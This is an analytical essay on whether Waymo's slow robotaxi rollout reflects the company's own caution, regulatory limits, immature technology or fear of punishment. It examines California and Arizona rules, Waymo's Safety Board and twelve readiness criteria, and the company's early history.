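# Waymo's gradual rollout: the company's choice or the regulators' constraint

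## Who can stop a Waymo car, and how to tell choice from constraint

Waymo is an American company that develops self-driving technology and runs a driverless taxi service. It began in January 2009 as a project inside Google. In December 2016 it took the name Waymo and became a separate subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In October 2020, nearly twelve years after the project began, it opened rides without a safety driver (an employee in the car who is ready to take over) to the general public in the Phoenix area.

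Alphabet controls Waymo, and outside investors hold part of it. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In October it took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

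Figures for Waymo's size go out of date within weeks, and counts from the same day can disagree. On November 17, 2026, Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, gave 15 cities, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 operating areas, citing the company. The two may differ only in how they group neighbouring cities. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Hong gives more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas in February 2026. By September, Waymo was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state data reported by Hubbard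 (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Waymo plans to multiply its fleet by five in fourteen months, which is not slow in any ordinary sense. The questions are why it took so long to get this far and why the service still grows piece by piece. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, but as separate enlargements in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

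An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving. Waymo calls its system the Waymo Driver. Driverless operation means driving on public roads with no human in the vehicle ready to take over. Engineers grade automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must resume control when those conditions end. Robotaxis are at Level 4, which means they need no human to take over but can drive themselves only within certain limits. Nobody sells a Level 5 car, which would have no such limits.

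Those limits make up the operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which a system is meant to drive. A car whose domain excludes freeways will cross a whole city on surface streets, however long that takes. The domain starts as an engineering matter, but in California it is also a legal one, because a manufacturer must state it when applying for a permit and get approval before extending it to new areas. The area where Waymo's cars are able to drive can therefore differ from the area where they are allowed to drive, and both can differ from the area where Waymo picks people up.

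### Who can forbid what

Waymo can keep its cars off any road for any reason, and no authority can make it launch. Before a launch, the company makes a readiness determination, an internal decision that the new release, area or vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It cannot overrule a public authority that has the power to refuse, and the authorities with that power vary by state.

No federal agency has to approve a driverless service before it starts, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not license them. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, as NHTSA explains, and the agency intervenes afterwards if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. It can then use investigations and recalls, and it has used both on vehicles with automated driving technology. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body, investigates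 crashes and makes recommendations. It cannot forbid anything, though its findings may lead others to act.

Vehicles on public roads are also subject to state law, which varies. California, whose rules its own Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls the most comprehensive in the nation, splits the decision between two agencies. The DMV decides whether and where driverless cars may use public roads. It can refuse a permit or impose narrower restrictions on a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather in which its cars may operate, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It has no authority over fares or over operations in other states.

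The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers for pay. It can refuse permission even if the DMV has already cleared the company's cars. But it leaves the safety of the driving to the DMV and concentrates on passenger matters, such as how a rider finds the right car or reaches a human in an emergency. CPUC staff describe this division of labour in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter that approved a large expansion.

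Cities in California cannot veto Waymo's service. In early 2026 San Diego's transit agency protested against that same expansion. It feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys and that the taxi trade would suffer, and it argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether such services come to them. The CPUC's staff dismissed the protest, saying it sought to reopen matters the Commission had already decided. Local officials have narrower powers. Under the DMV's rules of April 2026, emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars during an incident, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a moving violation. In other states, a city's powers depend on what the state has left to it.

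### Four explanations and their signs

A permit requirement slows a company only if it is a binding limit, meaning a rule that keeps the company from doing as much as it otherwise would. A rule that Waymo would have followed anyway does not bind, so the existence of a permit requirement does not show that it slowed Waymo down.

The same rule can constrain a company at one time and not at another. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after several of them had entered an active construction zone. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then also suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV's order has no force. If Waymo would have suspended them in California anyway, the order has not yet changed where its cars drive. It would start to constrain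 Waymo if the company thought its cars were fit to return and the DMV disagreed.

The opposite case is an unused permission, something a company is allowed to do but does not yet do. It shows that the company was not held back by lacking that particular permission, but it does not show what did hold the company back.

Waymo's gradual rollout has four possible explanations. Waymo may have chosen to go slowly because it judged the risk too high by its own standard, even though the technology and the law allowed it to go faster. An authority may have slowed the company by refusing permission or taking a long time to grant it. Waymo may have wanted to go faster but lacked the technology or the money. Or it may have thought the driving safe enough but held back because it expected punishment, such as a suspended permit, a recall or a hostile new law. Each explanation should leave somewhat different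 evidence.

| What one might observe | Waymo chose the pace | An authority imposed it | Technology or money was not ready | Waymo expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission left unused | Yes | No, unless a further approval is still outstanding | Yes | Yes |
| Requests for more than the rules allow | Few, and only once its own tests are complete | Yes, with cars ready to go | Some, if the company files well ahead of need | Few, and fewer after bad publicity |
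| Missed targets | Seldom, since a cautious company can set modest ones | Yes, but only where an approval came late | Yes, including in places that require no permit | Yes, mostly after an accident, perhaps a rival's |
| Stops | Before any order, and everywhere the same fault could occur | After an order, and only where it applies | When the cars fail or run short, until there is a remedy | Before an order, but after officials have begun to ask questions |

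Unused permission is the easiest of these signs to find, since permits and service maps are public, but it is also the least informative. Suppose two robotaxi companies, Alder and Birch, hold identical permits to drive in the same city in all weather, and both take their cars off the road when it rains. Alder's cars handle rain about as well as an average human driver, but its managers want them to do much better before they carry passengers through a storm. Birch's cars cannot detect lane markings in rain and stop in traffic, and its managers would start rainy-day service tomorrow if the engineers could fix that. Alder is being cautious while Birch lacks the technology, but their permits, service maps and behaviour in rain are the same.

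Test results would distinguish Alder from Birch, but companies publish them selectively. A public target helps. If Birch promised rain service by spring and missed the date, inability becomes the more likely explanation. The arrival of a fix also helps, because Birch would launch as soon as its cars could handle rain, while Alder would keep testing. The companies' statements about themselves help very little. After the freeway order, a Waymo spokesperson told Paoletto that "safety is at the foundation of everything we do", and a company in any of the four positions would say the same.

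Prudence and inability are also harder to separate in practice than they are with Alder and Birch. Any driving system handles rain with some rate of error, and somebody has to decide what rate is good enough. One test is whether a bolder company with the same cars and money would have launched. If so, Waymo's restraint was a choice, but if even a reckless company would have had nothing it could sell, the technology was the constraint.

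Sometimes a company leaves a permission unused because it still needs another one. On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a much larger driving area for Waymo that included San Diego. Riders there got access only at the start of September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, September 2, 2026). Waymo could not charge fares in the new area until the CPUC also agreed, so looking only at the DMV's permit would make the gap of more than nine months look like restraint by the company. Waymo took 68 days to file its request with the CPUC. The agency approved it 198 days later, including two weeks when Waymo was answering a request for more information. San Diego opened within 19 days of the approval.

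Waiting for the CPUC probably accounts for some of the 198 days, since the quick opening suggests that the cars were more or less ready. But the plan in November 2025 was already to open San Diego in the middle of 2026, so the wait can hardly have delayed the opening by more than two or three months. Waymo also opened Denver and Tampa at the same time as San Diego, and the CPUC has no authority in either place, which would fit a company working to its own launch schedule.

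A request for permission to expand shows that a company wants the option, but not that it wants to use it now. The area that the DMV approved in 2025 was far larger than the area Waymo served. It runs from the Mexican border to Ventura County in the south, and includes Sacramento and Santa Rosa in the north. Filing early has little downside when approval may take most of a year. A request is much stronger evidence of outside constraint if the company has cars and staff ready, and if it starts service within days or weeks of approval.

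Missed targets are useful evidence because the company itself has said what it wanted. According to Hong, Waymo said in February 2026 that its new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. It served six metropolitan areas then and 15 by mid-November, so it had added about nine. If "expand into" meant opening to riders and not merely starting tests, Waymo was well short with six weeks to go. The shortfall alone doesn't reveal the cause, but checking each city would help, because a late permit can explain a delay only where one is required, whereas a shortage of cars or a persistent software fault would affect every city.

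Several causes of delay can also operate at once, and the one that lasts longest then sets the launch date. If the cars need until 2020 to drive safely without a human, it doesn't matter whether the permit arrives in 2015 or 2018. Removing a real obstacle may therefore not speed up the launch, and an authority may have been obstructive without delaying it.

Expected punishment is the hardest of the four to establish because, as with a free choice, the company stops or doesn't start without an order. A halt before any official has shown interest suggests that the company was applying its own standard. The freeway pause outside California is less clear, because it came after the DMV had acted. Waymo may have paused there out of caution, since the same software drives its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco and a fault in one city is a fault in the other. Or it may have expected officials elsewhere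 to follow California and preferred to act first.

Comparing states offers a further test. If Waymo is more cautious where the authorities can hurt it most, fear of them explains some of its caution. Similar behavior in strict and lenient states would make it more likely that Waymo is following its own standard. It could also mean that Waymo is as careful in Arizona as in California only because it fears NHTSA, which can open an investigation over a crash in any state.

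## How Waymo decides that its cars are ready

If Waymo sets its own pace, people inside the company must sometimes decide to wait. Three papers by Waymo staff explain who those people are and what evidence they use. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) sets out the tests and the review that follows them. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company argues in writing that those tests are good enough. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the twelve criteria for a launch and the roles of the people who apply them. All three papers describe methods, and none gives the results for a particular launch.

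Waymo makes a readiness determination before it enters a new city, installs new software that affects safety, introduces a new vehicle or major new hardware, or takes the test driver out of the car.

### Testing the car, the driving and the service

Webb and colleagues divide the technology into three layers. The hardware layer is the vehicle with its sensors, computers, steering and brakes. If the power steering or power brakes fail in an ordinary car, a person can still turn the wheel or press the pedal. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so Waymo requires duplicate steering and braking actuators, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Engineers write requirements for each part and test the part against them. For example, a car that will use freeways needs forward sensors with a longer range than one that keeps to residential streets with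 a 25 mph limit.

Waymo judges the behaviour layer, the software that drives, on whether it avoids crashes, completes trips and obeys traffic rules. Some of the evidence comes from prepared scenarios, which engineers run mostly in simulation and sometimes on a closed course. One programme has thousands of scenarios in which only immediate braking or steering will prevent a collision, many of them caused by another road user's mistake. Engineers run the same scenarios with a simulated human driver, called NIEON, and compare the outcomes. NIEON represents a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger, which is a higher standard than the average motorist.

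Before a launch, Waymo also runs what Webb and colleagues call a simulated deployment. Engineers replay old driving records with the new software in control, or send cars out with test drivers and simulate only the moments after a driver took over. For example, when a test driver grabs the wheel because a cyclist has swerved, engineers simulate the next few seconds as if the driver had done nothing. They record a predicted collision if the simulated car hits the cyclist. The result depends on how they expect the cyclist to react, which Webb and colleagues acknowledge is fairly uncertain. Webb and colleagues are also unsure which human crash rates make a fair comparison, because crash records rarely match the roads and conditions in which Waymo drives.

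At first Waymo had little choice but to rely on predictions. By September 2020 its cars had driven themselves for more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of those miles were driverless. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had estimated in 2016 that demonstrating safety by mileage alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and perhaps billions.

The operations layer covers the work around the driving, such as coordinating with police and fire crews, protecting test drivers from fatigue, and assisting cars remotely. Remote staff can give a car information or direct it to pull over, but they cannot steer it. Before a release, Waymo uses a risk management programme to rank the remaining problems and assign each to a team. After the release, it collects reports from employees, riders, suppliers and the public through a field safety programme.

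Engineers on call around the clock can take all or part of the fleet off the road. A committee with members from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams reviews incoming information and decides whether to do more. This is evidently the committee that Waymo's recall filings call the Field Safety Committee. It began a series of meetings in April 2026 that preceded a recall over freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. The committee is below the Safety Board, which is made up of executives from safety, engineering and product.

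### What counts as an unreasonable risk

The Safety Board has to decide whether the new release is free of unreasonable risk in its intended setting. It does not require that the car never cause harm. Favarò and colleagues (2023) took their definitions of risk and unreasonable risk from ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

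This definition contains no number, and it does not settle whose moral concepts count. Suppose a new release halves the rate of minor bumps but slightly raises the predicted rate of serious injuries to pedestrians. Waymo's reviewers would give the serious injuries more weight, since Webb and colleagues write that the company pays most attention to severe events, but the reviewers would decide how much more. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the definition rests on a need for public consensus about acceptable risk, and in 2025 that industry and regulators had yet to agree on minimum benchmarks. Until they agree, Waymo's experts set the company's targets.

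Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers only partly settles how safe they must be before launch. Webb and colleagues consider the ordinary driving test too low a bar, and they do not think it is enough for a car to avoid the errors of drunk or distracted people. But a company can still choose how strict a human benchmark to use and by how much its cars must beat it. Waymo also makes the comparison after launch. According to a recall report filed with NHTSA, when the Safety Board met in December 2025 to review how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses, it considered how often human drivers illegally pass such buses.

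Waymo sets out its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For each testing method, the writers must justify the criterion and provide credible evidence that the system meets it. They then check whether the criteria together cover the known hazards and whether staff follow the written procedures. They need to check coverage because a single method can miss hazards. The collision avoidance programme, for example, tests only how the car responds to dangers that others create, so other methods have to cover dangers that the car creates itself.

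Favarò and colleagues conceded in 2023 that, even in a safety case, "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS" (automated driving system). Waymo was still developing its safety case in March 2023, more than two years after it had opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area, so the formal document cannot have governed that launch. Waymo says the launch was governed by the tests and reviews described in the 2020 paper.

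### Twelve criteria and three levels of approval

In plain words, the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues published in 2025 ask the following:

1. System safety: have engineers looked for the ways in which faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse could cause harm, and dealt with those that exceed the risk target?
2. Cybersecurity: how easily could an attacker break in, and how much damage could follow?
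3. Verification and validation: does the system pass the test attached to each written requirement, and how dangerous are the failures that remain?
4. Collision avoidance: when another road user creates a danger, how well does the car avoid or soften the crash compared with the model driver?
5. Predicted collision risk: how many collisions per million miles should Waymo expect at each level of severity, compared with human drivers?
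6. Impeded progress: how often will cars stop or slow improperly, hold up other vehicles or need staff to retrieve them?
7. Rules of the road: how reliably does the car obey traffic law?
8. Vulnerable road users: how does the car behave close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists?
9. High severity: has Waymo found and tested the foreseeable situations most likely to cause grave injury?
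10. Conservative severity estimates: what is the worst plausible result of each known bug, and has somebody dealt with it?
11. Risk management: has Waymo reviewed every remaining risk above "very low", and is it resolving each one on time?
12. Field safety: can staff spot new hazards on the road and suspend service if necessary?

Several of these criteria measure Waymo's work more than its cars. A release can meet the risk management criterion with problems still open if staff have tracked and approved each one. Separate reviews cover whether Waymo has the staff and emergency procedures to support the service. The company may add another review when it substantially changes the vehicle, for example by adopting a new model or sensor suite.

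None of the twelve criteria measures the harm of delaying a launch, though Webb and colleagues cite the argument, from a 2017 RAND study, that holding automated cars back until they are extraordinarily safe could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over many years. A reviewer who applied only these criteria would have many reasons to delay a launch but no reason to speed it up, so any push to go faster has to come from elsewhere in the company.

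Each testing method has an expert owner who runs it, recommends its targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. The Board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which should stop anyone from changing them after seeing the results.

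Anyone at Waymo can submit a concern, senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, and risks above "very low" go on a list with deadlines. But in the process Favarò and colleagues describe, neither the owners nor the steering committee has a veto, and no criterion outranks the others. The Board weighs all the results together, because Waymo has no way of combining such different risks into a single number. A release with one bad result may therefore pass, though a single event can be serious enough to block it.

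The Board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, put the release on a few cars first, cap the fleet's miles, or allow fewer miles in one city than in another. These limits are consistent with Waymo's visible growth, which is piecemeal even where the company already holds a permit. They also make refusals harder to recognise, because a board with doubts can approve a release for a small area and a few thousand miles, which looks like an ordinary launch from outside.

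### One new city, step by step

Before Waymo opens in a city with heavier rain than any it serves, staff first drive there by hand, then with the Waymo Driver in control and a test driver ready to take over. In California, state rules from April 2026 require companies seeking a permit to complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and 50,000 more without one, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Waymo does not publish how many miles its own reviewers want.

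The owners of the testing methods then report. The software may already be approved for rain of a certain intensity, but a wetter city will expose it to such rain more often, and Waymo will be less sure how it performs there. Waymo publishes neither its predictions for a city nor its mileage caps, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the engineers predict one injury crash per million miles, but have so little data from wet streets that the true rate could be three. If the Safety Board caps the first month at 100,000 miles, it should expect 0.1 injury crashes, or 0.3 on the pessimistic estimate. If it allows a million miles, it should expect one, or three. The cap limits the harm Waymo can do before it learns which estimate was right, though it doesn't make any single mile safer.

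| Step | Who decides | What outsiders can know |
|---|---|---|
| Set targets for the release | Method owners recommend, the steering committee reviews, the Safety Board approves | How Waymo sets some of the targets, but not the full set of pass marks |
| Test on the city's streets | Waymo, within the state's rules | California's minimum mileage, not Waymo's |
| Compare collision avoidance with the model driver | The method owner reports | The model, but not the scenarios or passing scores |
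| Predict crashes per million miles | The method owner reports | The method and some human benchmarks, but not the prediction |
| Approve the release, its limits and its mileage | The Safety Board | Nothing, unless Waymo announces it |
| Obtain permits | In California, the DMV and the CPUC | The permitted area and conditions |
| Watch the first weeks | Field safety staff | Reported crashes and recalls, but not the internal alarm levels |

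If the new service stays small for a year, outsiders cannot tell whether the Board's cap is limiting it or Waymo has too few cars.

Announcing launch dates early also complicates the decision. In November 2025, Waymo promised to open in San Diego in mid-2026, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The software that would carry the first riders had almost certainly not had its final review by then. Any company has to plan ahead, and Waymo could still have postponed the opening. But once a date is public, the Safety Board can't refuse the launch without breaking Waymo's promise, and the board's members are Waymo executives.

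### Refusals, audits and critics

The best evidence that Waymo chose its pace would be a list of launches that its reviewers stopped even though it had the permits and the cars, but Waymo has published no such list. The closest evidence is a footnote in the 2025 paper, where Favarò and colleagues write that a single event can block an entire deployment or restrict one already under way, and that both have happened, but don't say when, where or why. The two earlier papers include a rule that Waymo delays a step if the review finds it unready, but no example of Waymo doing so.

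Decisions after launch are better documented, because Waymo has to explain its recalls to the federal government. In April 2026, it restricted driving on the same day that one of its cars encountered a flooded road, and the Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. This shows that the company can act quickly on a hazard it has seen, but not how often the Board turns down a launch because of a hazard it predicts.

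Outside auditors have reviewed parts of the process. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had reviewed its programme for working with emergency crews. Waymo (2025) announced two broader audits by the same firm, which took several months. For the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check that the policies were being followed. For remote assistance, they also spent several days on site. The auditors found that Waymo's practices matched an international standard for assurance arguments and guidance from an industry consortium.

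These audits make it less likely that Waymo wrote the safety case just for publicity. However, they covered only procedures. Waymo's announcement does not mention any judgment by TÜV SÜD on whether the targets were strict enough, whether a given city was ready, or whether the Safety Board had decided well.

The oldest objection is to safety cases in general. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2020 that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Waymo itself uses one of Leveson's hazard-analysis methods, STPA. Favarò and colleagues replied in 2023 that each argument in Waymo's safety case has a column for its limitations and another for counterarguments. Certified safety experts who neither designed nor ran the tests write the case. The people who run the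 tests check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

This is a reasonable defence against honest error, but a weaker one against commercial pressure, because the test owners, writers, reviewers and Board all work for the company that wants to launch. Engineers who fear that a release is unsafe can put their concerns in writing, but people responsible for the product help decide what happens next. Waymo says it publishes its method partly so that outsiders can criticise it, but outsiders have not seen the targets and so can't criticise those.

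Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the legal scholar William Widen made a different criticism in 2023. They objected to judging automated cars by net risk, meaning whether the cars do less harm overall than human drivers. A fleet could pass that test and still drive unacceptably in some situations, such as around emergency vehicles. Waymo accepts the point. Favarò and colleagues cite Koopman and Widen, call the choice between overall rates and individual events a false one, and include both kinds of test among the twelve criteria. How Waymo resolves conflicts between the two remains an open question.

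*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by Waymo's own count, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is more than 3,600 times the driverless mileage of September 2020, and the record makes it hard to believe that Waymo's approval process is grossly careless. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the record has limits because the software and vehicles keep changing. Waymo drove many of those miles with releases it no longer uses, and each new release needs a new prediction.

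Waymo's crash statistics cover only the releases it approved, so even a flawless record would not show whether the company could safely have moved faster. Its reviews may have delayed a launch that would have been just as safe two years earlier, or they may have stopped releases that would have hurt people.

### How much of the process comes from regulators

Waymo's process centres on "unreasonable risk", a term that US law also uses to define motor vehicle safety. The Safety Board is therefore deciding in advance much the same question that a federal investigator might raise later. This approach is equally consistent with a company following its own high standards and one trying to avoid trouble with regulators.

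Webb and colleagues draw on ISO 26262 but do not follow it strictly, because it was not written for cars that drive themselves through unpredictable traffic. They also found no accepted measure of what counts as safe enough. Waymo's process went well beyond what any American rule required in 2020.

Waymo has also influenced the regulators. In April 2021 it proposed to NHTSA that manufacturers should certify their own safety cases, as a first step towards regulation. Five years later California made "a structured safety case" a condition of its permits, according to Fredly. Waymo was well prepared by then, so the requirement is unlikely to have slowed it down. The minimum test mileage is unlikely to have done so either. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so even if each were only a mile long, its fleet would cover 50,000 miles in less than a day. A new competitor may find both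 rules much harder to meet.

California's approval also depends partly on Waymo's own judgment. The application that the California DMV must approve relies on the manufacturer's own certifications and test results. When Waymo applied to the CPUC to carry paying passengers in a larger area, it said that its own readiness evaluations had guided every mile its cars drove. The agencies start from the company's account, though they can ask for more evidence or refuse.

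Waymo's internal process deliberately includes some concern about how the authorities will react. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues wrote that some of Waymo's methods use a broad definition of risk, which includes how risky the driving feels to people and the legal risk of breaking traffic laws or the wider rules for operating on public roads. The company's lawyers also sit on the committee that responds to events in the field. When Waymo restricts its cars, its staff may be considering both injuries and a suspended permit, and even the full minutes of their meeting might not show which concern decided the matter.

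## Google's early decisions and Arizona, 2012–2020: no permit required

In autumn 2012, Google had software that kept a car in a single freeway lane while the person behind the wheel stayed ready to take over. The company might have put this feature on sale years before anyone could hail a driverless taxi. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later told reporters that the company had seen highway driving as a quick way to market, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. Permits were not the obstacle, since California did not adopt its first rules for testing automated cars until September 2014.

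Google dropped the feature after letting its own employees try it. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published when the project still belonged to Google, describes the trial. Volunteers from outside the team commuted in Lexus cars, merging onto the freeway themselves before switching the system on. They liked it, and one woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But they also stopped watching the road, even though they had promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew that a camera was recording them. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

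The industry calls this the handoff problem. Waymo cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17. A car at 65 mph covers about 1,600 feet in 17 seconds. The driver also has to work out what is happening around the car before acting. Google spent some time on ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that would need no human help. It also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

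Later versions of the story are more dramatic. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*, Waymo showed reporters videos in 2017 of tests dating from 2013. An employee had napped at the wheel, and Krafcik said the company changed course a couple of days later. The company's 2015 post had put the trial in late 2012 and did not mention anyone sleeping. Krafcik had not yet joined the company at the time of the trial, and by 2017 Waymo was arguing against any system that hands control back to a human, so it had a reason to tell the story vividly. In each account, though, the testers stopped paying attention and Google gave up a product because of it.

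Stopping work on the feature looks like Google's own choice, because bolder companies launched similar products. *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* (Matousek) compares the feature to Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise, both of which went on sale. Google may also have had commercial reasons, since it did not sell cars and would have needed a manufacturer to build the feature in.

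The choice also slowed the company down, because a car that can never hand control to its passenger has to handle everything on its route, including the rare situations that a freeway feature leaves to the driver. Some of Waymo's later trouble with unfinished technology therefore stems from the decision, made partly for safety, to attempt the harder task.

How careful the early team was from day to day is harder to establish. In 2010, each test car carried a trained safety operator in the driver's seat and an engineer beside them to watch the software, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*. The commuter trial was looser, and Google learned that people stop paying attention by letting it happen on public freeways, among other drivers who had not agreed to take part. Google's (2015) monthly report lists its cars' accidents, including a Prius that another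 vehicle rear-ended at a traffic light in 2012. But a list of collisions is a poor measure of risk-taking because it omits lapses that didn't end in a crash, such as that of the man looking for his laptop.

### What Arizona required

Arizona advertised that it required no special approval for automated cars when Uber moved tests there in December 2016. State officials wrote in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that "there are no special permits or licensing required". Automated cars needed the same registration as any other vehicle.

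Governor Doug Ducey's executive order of August 25, 2015 allowed companies to test and operate automated cars with or without a person inside. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, the order's only requirement for operating the driving system was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. The governor also created an oversight committee, but its job was to help developers as well as to promote public safety.

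Under a second order, dated March 1, 2018, a company with a person in the car had only to follow existing federal and state law. A company that wanted to run cars with nobody inside had to send the transportation department a written statement acknowledging that the cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, and that they satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The company also had to state that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition", which means that a car can make itself reasonably safe if its driving system fails, for example by stopping. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the department had no process for checking whether it was accurate.

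The Arizona Daily Star described the order as "new, stricter rules", partly because the order told companies running driverless cars to comply with NHTSA's voluntary standards. That was formally stricter, but the NTSB found that NHTSA's guidance contained little specific advice on how to meet its goals, and NHTSA neither required companies to submit safety reports nor approved the ones it received.

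Arizona's main control over companies came after they had begun operating. The state could suspend or revoke a company's permission if the company broke the law, according to the US Energy Department's Alternative Fuels Data Center. Companies also depended on the governor's goodwill, because the legislature did not write much of the 2018 order into law until 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Until then, the governor could presumably have changed the terms on his own, since he had set them that way. Ducey showed little sign of wanting to. By March 2018 General Motors, Waymo, Uber and Intel had all tested cars in the state, and he was promoting it as a national leader, according to Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey updates autonomous vehicle executive order*.

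### From an empty driver's seat to a public service

Google had completed a single driverless trip well before this. In October 2015, one of its cars took Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, from a park to a doctor's office in Austin, Texas, with no test driver on board. The car had a top speed of 25 mph and no steering wheel, and Google soon clashed with California's regulators over that design. The public service in Phoenix opened five years after the Austin trip.

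On October 19, 2017, Waymo began testing a Chrysler Pacifica minivan in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat. An employee rode in the back, according to *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017). The test began more than four months before Arizona's second order, so Waymo did not have to file even a written statement.

Waymo (2017) announced the tests in November. The company said it would invite members of the public to ride in these cars "over the next few months", starting with its early riders, who had been trying the service since April. It said the cars would eventually cover a region larger than Greater London.

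Waymo's plans grew in 2018. In March it ordered up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Pace electric cars, at an estimated cost of more than $1 billion, and in May Alphabet announced plans for up to 62,000 more Pacificas. Krafcik expected to start a ride service by the end of the year and move quickly to driverless rides for the public. On November 13, *Waymo Could Launch Its First Driverless Ride Service in December* (Corbett, 2018) relayed a report that the launch was only weeks away.

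Waymo One opened in December, but with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo first offered the service to hundreds of its existing early riders, who paid fares, could bring guests, and were no longer under a non-disclosure agreement (Waymo, 2018). By then the company had given some early riders trips without a driver, and it expected to add such trips to the new service "gradually".

Waymo took almost two more years to open driverless rides to the public. During 2020, only 5–10% of its rides were fully driverless, and those went to early riders who had signed non-disclosure agreements. On October 8, 2020, the company opened driverless rides to all Waymo One members, then to new customers over the following weeks (Waymo, 2020).

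| Plan | When Waymo announced it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invite the public to ride with nobody in the driver's seat | November 2017, for "the next few months" | Some early riders had such trips by December 2018, and the general public from October 2020 |
| Start a ride service and move rapidly to driverless rides | March 2018, for the end of the year | The service opened in December 2018 with safety drivers |
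| Buy up to 20,000 Jaguars | March 2018 | Waymo's whole fleet was roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| Add up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans | May 2018 | Same fleet figure |

The vehicle orders were upper limits, so they didn't commit Waymo to buying every car. Even so, they totaled 82,000 vehicles, about twenty times the fleet Waymo was running eight years later. Planning on that scale suggests that Waymo didn't expect to spend two more years with a driver in nearly every car.

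### Why Waymo missed its target

Permits cannot explain the delay. Arizona had allowed cars with nobody inside since 2015, and it did not add an approval that Waymo had to wait for. In November 2019, the NTSB criticised the state for still having no approval process. A lack of money is not a convincing explanation either, because Waymo had just ordered more than a billion dollars' worth of cars.

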